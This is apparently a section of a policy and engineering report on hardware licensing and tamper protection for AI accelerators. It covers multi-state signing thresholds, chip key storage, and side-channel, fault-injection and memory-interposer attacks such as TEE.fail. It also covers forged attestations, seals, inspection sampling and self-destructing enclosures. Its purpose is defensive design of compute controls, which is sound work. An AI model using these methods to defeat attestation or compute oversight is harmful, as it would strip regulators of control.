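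### The wider argument over escrow

Proposals for guaranteed police access returned in the 2010s. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, made three general objections. Guaranteed access conflicts with forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each session key after use so that a later theft can't expose old messages. It also makes systems more complex, and therefore more likely to contain flaws. And it concentrates valuable keys where attackers can find them. If the system is used internationally, other governments will also demand access, and someone has to decide which of them to trust.

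Denning, an outside reviewer of the Clipper programme, and Smid, who managed it, give the best case for escrow. They argued that court-authorised wiretaps had been essential in solving serious crimes, and that escrow could preserve them while giving the public stronger encryption. To obtain a key, police had to certify the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the chip's serial number, and a government attorney had to confirm the authorisation. Two agencies then had to cooperate, and both kept logs. This process is more accountable than letting police break into devices in secret.

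Blaze replied years later that police had coped without escrow. Of 3,194 wiretaps in the latest official count he cites, investigators met encryption in six, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. That count predates the spread of encrypted messaging on smartphones, so it doesn't show whether police could cope without escrow today. Theft would remain a danger even if every step in the Clipper procedure were lawful and well recorded, because a spy who copied both agencies' databases would have all the keys.

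### What carries over to licences

A licence issuer doesn't need its customers' data keys, because checking a licence reveals nothing about a customer's data or model. CNAS contrasts this with Clipper and argues that well-designed controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. The objection about forward secrecy therefore doesn't apply to a plain licence check, but the objections about complexity and concentrated keys still do, since the issuing key is an even more concentrated target than Clipper's database.

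An issuer that keeps copies of the chips' device keys is in effect running a key escrow. Someone who stole those copies could forge licences or impersonate chips, depending on what the keys are for. If the chips also used these keys to encrypt customers' data, the issuer could decrypt it, much as the Clipper chip's escrowed keys were meant to let the US government decrypt phone calls.

An issuer can avoid most of this if each chip generates its own key pairs, but Petrie's symmetric-key blocks need secrets that the issuer also holds. Those secrets should be used only to authorise the blocks, and the issuer should guard its database of them as carefully as it would a signing key.

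Clipper's commercial failure is a weaker guide to what would happen with accelerators. A caller who disliked Clipper could use other encryption, and Denning and Smid acknowledged that people determined to avoid government access would do so. A company that needs thousands of advanced accelerators has far fewer alternatives, which makes a licence harder to avoid than Clipper was and gives its issuer much more power.

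### Who can switch off whose chips

An issuer can disable a chip by refusing to sign its next licence. If one government controlled the issuing key, it could use this power against smugglers, but also to extract concessions from an ally or to cripple a rival's industry during a crisis. Foreign buyers would have to trust every future government of that country as well as the present one. Nvidia already opposes kill switches in its GPUs.

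A single national issuer can respond quickly to a theft and does not have to negotiate each decision. It may suit export controls, where one government sets the conditions anyway. In an agreement between rival states, each would probably want a share of the control.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states. Those states could then disable someone's chips only if they all agreed. The drawback is that each state could license chips, including its own, that the others wanted to stop.

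If *k* of *n* states must sign a licence, any *k* can grant one and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. Lowering *k* makes it easier to grant licences wrongly but harder to refuse them wrongly, a tradeoff similar to the one between protecting a key from theft and protecting it from loss.

| Who must sign | Who can stop a chip | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| One national issuer | That state | Foreign owners depend on one government |
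| Any one of five states | All five together | Each state can license whatever it likes |
| Any three of five | Any three | A bloc of three can act against the other two |
| All five | Any one | One refusal stops every chip |

If all five states must sign each renewal, even rare refusals add up. Suppose, again for illustration, that the states renew licences every month for five years, and each state has an independent 1% chance of refusing each time. The chance of at least one deadlock is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If three signatures were enough, it would be about 0.06%. But states don't refuse independently. If three of the five are close allies, one dispute could lead all three to withhold their signatures.

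Aarne and Petrie examine the same problem for the rules that a chip enforces. In their basic scheme, all the approving states must sign each firmware update, which expires after perhaps three months. If the states couldn't agree on the next update, every chip would lock. A state that had secretly found a way around the control on its own chips could veto the update and shut down everyone else's. They warn that even the possibility of this might make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

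Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number of states extend the life of the current firmware. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If an extension needed a majority of three states, two could refuse together and make demands of the third. One possible remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and blocks conflicting approvals. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

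Deadlock would be less dangerous if a chip whose permission had expired fell back to running only small computations or models that the states had already approved, instead of locking completely. Hospitals, for example, could keep using an approved model while governments argued about new training runs. However, Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be technically very difficult in early versions, and states that could no longer do frontier research would still have a serious grievance.

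Some states might want the veto. Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement in which each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power, giving a state that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. But a dispute over something unrelated, such as a border or a tariff, could then stop AI research and services around the world.

Voting by majority or supermajority avoids giving every state a veto, but a major state would probably demand enough votes to block decisions on its own. If a decision needs *k* of *n* votes, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which would leave the others with exactly the *k* votes they need.) Adding participants makes abuse harder but slows decisions. If every state must approve a new restriction, the state most willing to accept risk determines how strict the rules can be.

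Petrie and Aarne propose that different kinds of update could require approval from different parties. States could also set different thresholds, such as unanimity for a new rule but only three of five signatures for a routine licence, so that a disagreement over the rules would not stop existing work. Longer licences would give owners some protection from sudden coercion, but would slow the response to smuggling.

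Governments would need to settle much of this before manufacture, because each chip must contain the public keys it will use to verify licences. With threshold signatures, the members could later give a new state a share of the signing key without changing the chips. Removing a state is harder, because if enough former and current members kept their old shares, they could still combine them to sign valid licences for as long as any chip accepted the key.

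## Protecting keys and checks inside the silicon

A chip's owner can still attack it even if the issuer guards its own keys well. The two targets are the device key, which proves the chip's identity, and the circuits that check whether a licence is valid. The key must last for years, including months without power in a warehouse, so protecting it starts with how the chip stores it.

### Where a chip can keep a secret

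Most chips store their secret keys in fuses. To set a fuse, factory equipment drives a strong current through a tiny link, which permanently changes the link's resistance. The stored value persists without power, but an electron microscope can reveal it, as Ermolov explained. A maker can encrypt the fused secret, as Intel did with its global wrapping key, but the chip then has to hide the wrapping key too.

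An antifuse starts as an insulator, and programming it punches a conducting path through a very thin layer of oxide. The path is much harder to see than a blown fuse, but it can still be read. The computer maker Raspberry Pi offered a prize for breaking its RP2350 microcontroller, and in January 2025 it announced that the security company IOActive had read a secret from the chip's antifuses with failure-analysis equipment.

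Battery-backed memory holds a key only while a small battery powers it, so an alarm circuit can erase the key almost instantly. Payment terminals work this way. But a flat battery also erases the key, and an honest owner's accelerator then loses its identity. Extreme cold can preserve the memory's contents for a while after the power is lost, so designers may add a temperature sensor.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) stores no key. In a common version, the chip reads some of its memory cells just after the power comes on. Tiny manufacturing differences tip most cells towards the same value every time, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Some cells waver, however. Suppose each cell gives the wrong value 5% of the time (an illustrative figure). A 128-bit key read from 128 cells would be correct in only

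0.95¹²⁸ ≈ 0.14%

of starts. If the chip used 11 cells for each bit and took the majority, the key would be correct 99.93% of the time. Even then, one or two chips in a cluster of 2,048 would fail at each restart, so real designs use stronger error correction.

Physically unclonable functions can sometimes be cloned. In 2013, Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin read the start-up pattern of one microcontroller and used an ion beam to alter a second one so that it produced the same pattern.

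| Storage | What remains with the power off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fuses | The value, in visible form | An electron microscope can read it |
| Antifuses | The value, in a form that is hard to see | Failure-analysis equipment can read it |
| Battery-backed memory | Nothing, once the battery is disconnected | A flat battery destroys the key |
| PUF in memory cells | No stored key, only the variations that produce it | The key appears in the chip at every use |

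The circuits around the storage need protection too. AMD's "Milan" generation of EPYC server processors has a root secret in its fuses, from which start-up code calculates a different attestation key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the code sets *K*(255) to the root secret and then repeatedly applies a one-way function:

*K*(*v* − 1) = *H*(*K*(*v*)).

Version 7 of the firmware receives *K*(7). It can calculate *K*(6) but not *K*(8), so an attacker who breaks old firmware can't impersonate a newer version.

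Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the root secret itself using only software, and could then forge attestations for any version. AMD had prevented software from reading the fuses but had not properly restricted writing to them. The attack started from a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with few details. It requires control of the host computer and the ability to load old firmware, both of which an owner has. Shen and Qin published their code, which brings the next attacker's *F* in the earlier cost model close to zero, and *c* is low because nobody has to open the chip.

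### Measuring what leaks out

Side-channel attacks infer a secret from a chip's power use, radio emissions or timing, all of which vary slightly with the data it processes. The same measurements can reveal which instructions a program executes, or the parameters of a machine-learning model, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026). An oscilloscope and a suitable probe are enough to attack weakly protected devices. An attack that doesn't require opening anything can leave no trace.

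A large accelerator should be harder to measure than a smart card because its other circuits create so much noise. If the useful signal has size *d* and the noise has size *σ*, an attacker who averages repeated measurements needs roughly

*N* ≈ (*σ*/*d*)².

If the signal is 1 milliwatt and the chip's power use fluctuates by 1 watt, the attacker needs about a million measurements. But the owner decides what else the chip does, and if the fluctuation falls to 10 milliwatts when the chip is idle, about 100 measurements are enough. (These figures are illustrative.) A designer therefore shouldn't count on the noise of a busy chip to protect a key.

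The main countermeasure is masking, in which the circuit splits each secret value into random shares and works on them separately, so no single measurement depends on the secret. Using two shares roughly squares the number of measurements an attacker needs, from 100 to 10,000 in the idle case. Masking protects less when the noise is low, which is when the chip needs protection most. It also requires more circuitry and a good source of randomness, and a careless layout can let the shares leak together.

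A chip can also limit how often it uses its key. At one attestation per minute, collecting a million signatures would take almost two years. Such a limit protects only against attacks that need many measurements.

### Forcing an error

An attacker can also make a circuit miscalculate by briefly disturbing its voltage or clock, or by hitting it with an electromagnetic pulse or a laser. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* puts the cheapest equipment at tens of dollars for voltage disturbances and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses. One error can undermine other protections if it changes a decision they depend on, such as whether secure boot accepts the firmware. A licence check is equally vulnerable, even if it contains no secret.

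*Keyless Entry* (2025) notes that researchers have widely attacked phones and connected devices this way. It uses electromagnetic pulses to attack flash storage designed to resist replayed data. A licensing scheme might rely on similar storage to record which licences a chip has used.

Fault attacks also work on large processors. Shen and Qin describe earlier work that used precisely timed faults to bypass the signature check in AMD's security processor, a small Arm core inside a much larger chip, and load malicious firmware. Nvidia's GPUs also start up under the control of a small security processor, so an attacker who wants to extract the key or control the start-up decision doesn't need to disturb the thousands of cores that do the AI work. Results from microcontrollers may therefore apply to accelerators despite the difference in size.

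Designers can repeat each important check, preferably at unpredictable moments. Suppose a disturbance defeats one check once in 1,000 attempts, and the attacker can try every second. The attacker would succeed in about 17 minutes on average. Defeating two independent checks in the same attempt would take about 12 days. The chip could also lock permanently after 100 failures, which would leave the attacker a 0.01% chance against the double check. However, an honest owner with an unreliable power supply might lose working chips this way.

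One fault can defeat both checks if they read the same corrupted number. The RP2350 had repeated checks and sensors for voltage disturbances, but other entrants in the same contest got past its protections with voltage and laser faults.

Faults can expose keys as well. If a chip avoids Sony's mistake by calculating each signature's secret number from the message and the private key, signing the same message twice uses the same number. A fault in one of the two calculations can then give an attacker the same kind of equation pair that exposed Sony's key. The chip can prevent this by mixing fresh randomness into the secret number and verifying each signature before releasing it.

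Debug ports, which engineers use to inspect and control a chip, may offer an easier way in. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* warns that a port left open in a finished product can let someone with standard tools access memory and firmware. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, say that Nvidia's GPUs disable one such port, JTAG, in confidential mode. The owner chooses whether to use that mode, so a control aimed at the owner would need the port closed in every mode.

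### Probing and editing the circuits

The most intrusive attacks reach the circuits. A focused ion beam can disable a check by cutting a wire or adding a new connection. Infrared light can pass through the back of the silicon and show what individual circuits are doing. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) lists both as ways to read out a chip's logic and memory. The machines are expensive, but an attacker can rent time on them from commercial laboratories.

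A common defence is a mesh of fine wires above the sensitive circuits. If an attacker cuts through it, the chip erases its keys. The mesh usually covers only the front of the chip, but accelerators are normally mounted face down, with the cooler pressed against the back. Removing the cooler exposes the back, which infrared light can penetrate. The chip can't run at full power for long without the cooler, but its small security processor doesn't need full power.

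Smaller features make this work harder. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, or about 98 per square micrometre. At that density, an infrared spot 0.2 micrometres across (an illustrative size) would cover about three transistors, so their signals would overlap. With more layers of metal, an ion beam also has to pass more wires without damaging them. Neither obstacle rules out an attack, since an attacker can look for larger structures or repeat a measurement.

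The same complexity works against an inspector. Suppose an inspector wants to image the whole H100 die at a resolution of 10 nanometres, with a microscope that records 50 million pixels per second. Each layer would take

8.14 × 10¹² / (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 163,000 seconds,

or 45 hours. Fifteen layers would take four weeks, and the inspector would have to destroy the chip. (The resolution, speed and number of layers are illustrative.) The attacker needs to find only one useful place, and a state that took part in the chip's design might already have the map. Advanced manufacturing therefore raises the cost of editing a finished chip but makes an alteration from the factory harder to find.

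### Intercepting data between chips

An attacker who can't reach a secret inside a chip may be able to read it as it travels to another chip. One way to do this is with an interposer, a device that sits in a connection, usually between a chip and its socket or memory module, and records the signals passing through. Nertney and Mandakolathur point out that interposers are common in the industry because engineers use them to debug new hardware.

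Encryption used to defend the link must also hide repetition. If the same data always produces the same encrypted result, an observer can recognise it without knowing the key. Nvidia's GPUs avoid this on the PCIe link to the host by using AES-GCM, a form of encryption that mixes in a 96-bit value that changes with every message. An authentication tag exposes altered messages, and both sides count messages, so the receiver rejects an old one that is sent again.

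Memory is harder to encrypt this way, because the processor may read any block at any time and must store the changing value for each. If every 64-byte block needed 8 bytes for that value and 8 for a tag (illustrative sizes), protecting a terabyte of data would take another quarter of a terabyte of memory. Chipmakers have therefore accepted weaker protection to encrypt more memory.

Accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100 avoid some of these exposed links by putting memory and processor in one package, where the connections are much harder to reach than a memory socket. But the data may have no other protection there. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, says that the H100 decrypts its inputs on arrival and processes everything in plaintext. Someone who opened a working package and tapped the memory connections would not have to break the encryption that protects the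 PCIe link.

Dividing the processor into several dies creates more such links. Designers often use one die to check the others. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* warns that an untrusted manufacturer could compromise that die, and that even an uncompromised one receives too little of the traffic to detect every malicious die. It calls for monitors physically separate from the shared connections. For an on-chip control, the simplest precaution is to keep the licence check on the same die as the circuits it restricts. Petrie and Aarne note that signals that never leave the main chip are much harder to modify, and that an attacker may be able to disconnect a component added later.

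### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, an attack made public in October 2025, used a $1,000 device to take keys from Intel server processors. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for a protected area such as an SGX enclave. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building the device, an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

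On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server, researchers obtained the Provisioning Certification Key, which the processor uses to certify the keys that sign its attestations. Intel's attestation service rated the server as fully up to date. Unlike the PCIe link, the server's memory used deterministic encryption. Observing a single signing operation was enough to recover a key, so limiting the number of signatures would not have helped.

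The researchers could use the stolen key to sign false attestations for both SGX and TDX on any computer. An attacker who steals a key from one machine can therefore hide any number of others from a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor. If the verifier accepts only a list of named processors, the attacker has to steal a key from one on the list.

The result for AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 EPYC server, the team extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk says that TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys from AMD's technology, but Chuang and colleagues claim to have done this only with Intel's.

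They presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to extract a key from an Nvidia GPU either. This attestation and a forged Intel one satisfied the checks in dstack, a software kit for running protected applications. They then ran an AI chat service and a programming tool without any protection, while a remote user would have seen valid evidence that both were protected.

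The Nvidia signature was real, but it didn't prove that the GPU was attached to the machine doing the work. The verifier had relied on the processor to prove that. On-chip controls should avoid this weakness. If a regulator wants to know what an accelerator is doing, the accelerator should sign its own measurements and a fresh nonce with its own key, and the regulator shouldn't have to trust the host.

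Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such physical attacks as out of scope but confirms that the method extends to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so they expect the weakness to last.

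### What GPU confidential computing promises

Nvidia's stated threat model is broader. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on PCIe and DDR memory, and exclude "sophisticated" ones, but they don't say exactly where the boundary lies. The system also stores customer data in the host's memory, where it relies on encryption from Intel or AMD. Those companies exclude the interposers that Nvidia's document includes. A customer who reads only the GPU threat model could therefore expect more protection than the complete server provides.

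In confidential mode, Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs, which the older Hopper generation left unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the processor and GPU together before the GPU releases its session keys.

Signed evidence is still incomplete in larger systems. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined Nvidia's B300, in which groups of up to eight GPUs can serve separate customers over a shared network. A customer can verify the GPUs' mode, but can't yet get signed evidence of the software that manages the network or the routes it has set up. A control that limits how many accelerators can exchange data would need this kind of evidence.

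The prominent GPU attacks of 2026 used software. GPUBreach, from the University of Toronto, flips bits in a graphics card's memory by accessing nearby cells in rapid succession. Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover* reports that it gave attackers control over GPU memory and leaked secret keys that one of Nvidia's cryptographic libraries stored there. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a similar attack, GeForge, that used an RTX 3060 gaming card to take over the host computer. These results are a good reason to keep device keys out of a GPU's ordinary memory, though they don't show that anyone can extract an H100's fused identity key.

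The lack of a well-known physical key theft from a data-centre GPU is only weak evidence that the keys are safe, because the hardware is expensive to ruin and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* had to speculate about components that its experiments couldn't reach. Academic designs don't supply the missing evidence either. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators and found that many had no memory encryption and so couldn't defend against physical threats.

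### When the owner has a laboratory

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that confidential computing separates the company that runs a chip from the one that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. The expected attacker is a cloud operator, or someone who has broken into its systems. A customer who distrusts one operator can choose another, and a large cloud company risks its reputation if someone finds an interposer in its servers. A chipmaker can therefore reasonably leave part of the protection to locked doors and security guards.

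With an on-chip control, the expected attacker is the person with physical access to the hardware. A smuggler can buy an interposer and several spare servers, and wouldn't lose customers by using them, as a cloud operator might. Protection that keeps a cloud operator out of a customer's data therefore may not withstand an owner with a laboratory, and its commercial success gives a regulator little evidence of whether it would.

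After TEE.fail, Intel advised anyone relying on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected, and noted that owners can identify the machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several services now check that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. Both measures can work for a customer choosing where to send data. A regulator could also use them to confirm that registered chips are still in an audited data centre. But they provide no evidence about missing chips, because those are in buildings that nobody has vetted.

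New schemes can inherit the exclusion without drawing attention to it. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes a way to prove properties of large AI models, such as how a developer trained them. It assumes that the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes attacks that use interposers or physically swapped GPUs. These limits are sensible for a research project, but if a treaty used the scheme to check a rival state, the scheme would not cover the attacks that state is best placed to carry out.

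A specification for an on-chip control should therefore state the attacker's budget and list each class of physical attack the design must withstand, including the equipment used and the number of chips sacrificed. Saying that the chip "supports confidential computing" doesn't specify any of this. If the maker can't commit to protecting the device key against those attacks, the regulator should assume that some keys will leak and treat attestations as one piece of evidence, alongside inspections and sales records. Licence checks would still need protection against fault injection and circuit editing.

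## Building enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering

If a chip can't protect its secrets from an owner with a laboratory, its designer can put it in an enclosure, which can also protect the memory, the voltage regulators and the wires connecting them. Tampering leaves marks on a tamper-evident enclosure for an inspector to find, while a tamper-respondent enclosure has to act before the attacker reaches anything useful.

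The choice between tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures depends mainly on whether an inspector will ever see the hardware, but building costs and the harm from false alarms matter too. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker and simpler to build, because they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. A scratch that looks like tampering takes up an inspector's time, whereas a self-destruct mechanism triggered by a cooling failure may destroy a working accelerator.

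### Seals, cameras and inspections

An intruder must damage a seal to get past it and can't easily replace it. An inspector might close a casing with a patch of varnish containing randomly scattered particles, photograph the pattern, and check a year later that it still matches the photograph. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing such methods from the monitoring of nuclear materials, which combines seals with round-the-clock cameras. They note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

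Most data centres already have cameras, but the owner controls them and could edit the recordings. An inspector therefore needs separate cameras, or cameras that sign their footage with a key the owner can't reach. The owner also decides who can pass through locked doors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from theft, calls for shielded racks and for entrance vestibules that stop anyone from following an authorised person inside. These measures protect against thieves and spies, but they don't stop an owner from authorising someone to tamper with the hardware.

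Repairs complicate matters because honest technicians also have to break the seal. Petrie and Aarne propose rules for maintenance access so that repairs can't disguise tampering. An inspector could, for instance, require a video of each repair and fit a new seal afterwards. O'Gara and colleagues caution that on-site inspections can only be so thorough, and in a large data centre inspectors will have to rely on samples.

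### How many chips to inspect

If an owner has altered a fraction *p* of the chips, and an inspector recognises a fraction *v* of the altered chips they examine, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*·*v*)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips have been altered and tampering always leaves visible marks, inspecting a random sample of 300 chips has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. The number of chips in the data centre hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these illustrative cases show.

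| Situation | Chance of finding an altered chip |
|---|---|
| 1% altered, marks always visible | 95% |
| 1% altered, inspector recognises half of them | 78% |
| 1% altered, inspector recognises one in ten | 26% |
| 0.1% altered, marks always visible | 26% |
| 1% altered, owner can withhold any three chips | 35% |
| 1% altered, all in the same racks, and inspector checks four whole racks | 4% |

If the inspector recognises only half of the altered chips, the sample has to double to about 600 to restore the 95% chance. Inspecting more chips does not help if a skilled attacker leaves no marks.

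In the last two cases, the sampling fails even though the seals work. A sample of 300 contains three altered chips on average, so an owner who is allowed to declare three of the chosen chips "away for repair" can often remove all the evidence. Inspectors should therefore count a missing chip as suspicious until they have seen it. The rack example assumes 72 accelerators per rack, so checking four whole racks covers 288 chips. This is convenient, but if the owner has altered every chip in 1% of the racks, it is only about as likely to find an altered chip as checking four chips chosen at random.

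How many altered chips matter depends on what the control is meant to prevent. DeepSeek's V3 training run used 2,048 chips. If an owner altered that many in a data centre of 100,000, a random sample of 300 would have a 99.8% chance of including at least one. If the same 2,048 were spread among a million chips, the chance would be 46%.

Ordinary wear also leaves marks. If 1% of unaltered casings look suspicious, the inspector will also find about three of these in the sample, and will need a more conclusive second test before accusing anyone of tampering.

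### Detecting an intrusion as it happens

An enclosure that no one will inspect has to detect intrusion itself. The usual method is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. A circuit inside measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge) and raises an alarm if a drill or blade changes the reading.

Other sensors guard against attacks that leave the mesh intact. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and rate of temperature change. They suggest distributing the sensors and letting each trigger the response independently, so an attacker can't disable the system at a single point. But every sensor adds its own false alarms. With ten independent sensors, each would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% a year to keep the enclosure's total at 0.1%.

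Radio monitoring covers the space inside the enclosure. A transmitter sends out radio waves, and a receiver records how they reflect off the walls and components. An object that enters the space changes this pattern. Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte demonstrated the idea in *Enclosure-PUF* and presented it as easy to retrofit to ordinary computers. It could suit a server casing that is too large or irregular to wrap in a mesh. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests of the radio prototype they cite used only metal probes, so it is unclear how well the method detects plastic or glass ones.

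### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

Erasing the keys is enough to protect a secret, such as encrypted model weights. But other people may also need to know about the attack, so that nobody trusts the accelerator again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate if the signal stops.

Erasing a key does not by itself stop an owner from using the chip, because a licence check needs no secret. The designer can make the chip depend on a secret, for example by encrypting its firmware with a key that tampering destroys. But if every chip uses the same firmware, one unencrypted copy is enough for an attacker to run them all, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee could leak it. In the earlier cost model, the leak would be part of *F* and add nothing to *c*. They also mention encrypting the accelerator's tuned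 coefficients, which are the settings it needs to run properly. If these differ from chip to chip, one chip's coefficients would be less useful on another, though an attacker who knew the tuning procedure might be able to recreate them.

The stronger response is to destroy the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as an optional addition to wiping secrets, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne compare three methods:

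- Capacitors can store enough charge to send a damaging voltage through the chip. This requires no change to the main chip, so it suits retrofitting.
- Thousands or millions of antifuses can permanently change the chip's circuits. The designer has to build them in from the start.
- A small electrical pulse can ignite nanothermite, a reactive material on the chip's surface, which burns intensely in one spot. They describe this as more experimental.

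All three methods need energy at the moment of the attack. A key in battery-backed memory disappears when the power fails, but a capacitor that has lost its charge can't destroy anything. An attacker might therefore leave the accelerator on a shelf until its battery is flat. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable the chip while enough charge remained, so an honest owner who neglected the battery would also lose the chip.

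### IBM's cryptographic cards

Tamper-respondent enclosures have protected banking keys for decades. Tech Monitor reported that IBM's 4758, a card that performs cryptography for a host computer, was the first product to receive the US government's highest security certification for commercial devices. According to IBM, the card erased its secrets if it detected penetration, radiation, or extremes of voltage or temperature.

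Immler, Obermaier and colleagues examined a later model, the 4765, and described some of its details in *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019). A flexible plastic envelope surrounds the electronics. It contains four layers of conducting tracks in a winding pattern, with gaps of no more than 0.3 millimetres on the most sensitive layer. The pattern varies from card to card, so an attacker can't use one card to learn the pattern of another. Opaque resin covers the envelope, and a light sensor inside detects an opening.

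The current card, the 4770, destroys its secrets and permanently disables itself when it detects tampering. This protection is active from the time of manufacture, so temperatures outside IBM's limits may trigger it even during shipping or storage. IBM ships the card in an insulated box with gel packs and specifies a range of −34°C to +60°C for transport. Once out of the box, the card must be stored above 1°C.

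Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the current top-rated devices from IBM and a smaller firm, Private Machines, but consider it unclear how well these would resist an attack by a state. In 2001, researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM card, the 4758, without breaching its enclosure. They exploited a flaw in the card's banking software, using a circuit board that cost about $1,000. An accelerator's enclosure would offer equally little protection against faulty firmware.

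IBM's cards show that companies can manufacture, ship and operate tamper-respondent hardware commercially. But people who buy the cards want the protection to work and will pay for insulated boxes to keep it from triggering by mistake. A customer who resents an on-chip control has no such motive, and may blame every destroyed accelerator on a false alarm.

### An envelope that generates its own key

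A battery-backed enclosure must monitor for tampering throughout its life, even when the device inside is off. In 2018, Vincent Immler of the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied and Integrated Security and colleagues described an envelope that needs no battery, a physical unclonable function (PUF) large enough to wrap around a circuit board. The device derives its key from the envelope's physical structure. Tampering damages that structure, so the envelope doesn't need to trigger an alarm while the power is off.

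*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) reports that the envelope measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres and is about 0.3 millimetres thick. Two layers of 16 copper electrodes cross each other, separated by insulating plastic, and two outer copper layers shield them from interference.

1. At the factory, a circuit inside the envelope measures the capacitance where the electrodes cross. Small manufacturing variations make the readings different in every envelope.
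2. The circuit turns the readings into a cryptographic key and uses it to encrypt the device's firmware or other secrets. It stores some correction data and then discards the key.
3. Each time the power comes on, the circuit first checks for broken or short-circuited electrodes. If it finds none, it repeats the measurements, corrects small errors and derives the key again.
4. If the key is right, the device decrypts its data and starts. If someone has damaged the envelope, the readings produce a different key and the data stays unreadable.
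5. While the device runs, the circuit keeps monitoring the mesh and can erase the decrypted secrets if it detects an attack.

The correction data deals with readings that fall near a boundary. Suppose the circuit sorts readings into intervals of 10 units, and one reading at the factory is 29. This belongs in the interval from 20 to 30, whose centre is 25, so the circuit stores the instruction "subtract 4". If noise later changes the reading to 31, the correction gives 27, which is still in the right interval. If a drill hole changes it to 12, the correction gives 8, which is in the wrong one. Someone who reads the stored instruction learns that the original value was 4 above the centre of an interval, but not which interval. (These numbers are illustrative.)

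### What happened when the designers drilled holes

In 2019, Immler and colleagues tested a successor to the envelope, a cover 14 centimetres square that manufacturers can make with standard flexible circuit-board technology instead of a custom process. Across the 115 covers they measured, the useful variations in capacitance were about 30 femtofarads, less than a thousandth of the total at each crossing but 17 times the measurement noise. Measuring each crossing ten times and averaging the readings took 0.4 seconds for the whole cover.

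The circuit compares electrodes in pairs, which gives 128 readings. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide cut at least one electrode in each layer and changed at least 23 readings. The team conservatively estimates that each reading contributes 3.46 bits of secret information, so an attacker would have to guess about 80 bits to recover 23 readings. The team also drilled holes and then repaired the electrodes. The table adds the time needed to try every possibility at an illustrative billion guesses per second, assuming the attacker knows all the undamaged readings.

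| Damage | Readings changed | Information destroyed | Time to try every possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 bits | 38 million years |
| 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 bits | 146 years |
| 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | 28 bits | 0.2 seconds |

The small hole, once repaired, had destroyed too little of the secret to prevent guessing, although a separate measurement of total capacitance still revealed the damage. Immler and colleagues doubt that an attacker could compromise the electronics through a single hole of this size. They also made the larger repair easier than it would be in practice by mending some electrodes on the inside before fitting the cover. Even so, a thousand computers could search 62 bits in less than two months. A state could afford that for one valuable device, but probably not for 10,000 accelerators.

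X-ray images showed the mesh but gave the team no useful information about the readings. The team aimed to stop only physical penetration by holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide, and its tests did not cover every kind of attack. The team suggests that a custom manufacturing process could make repairs harder.

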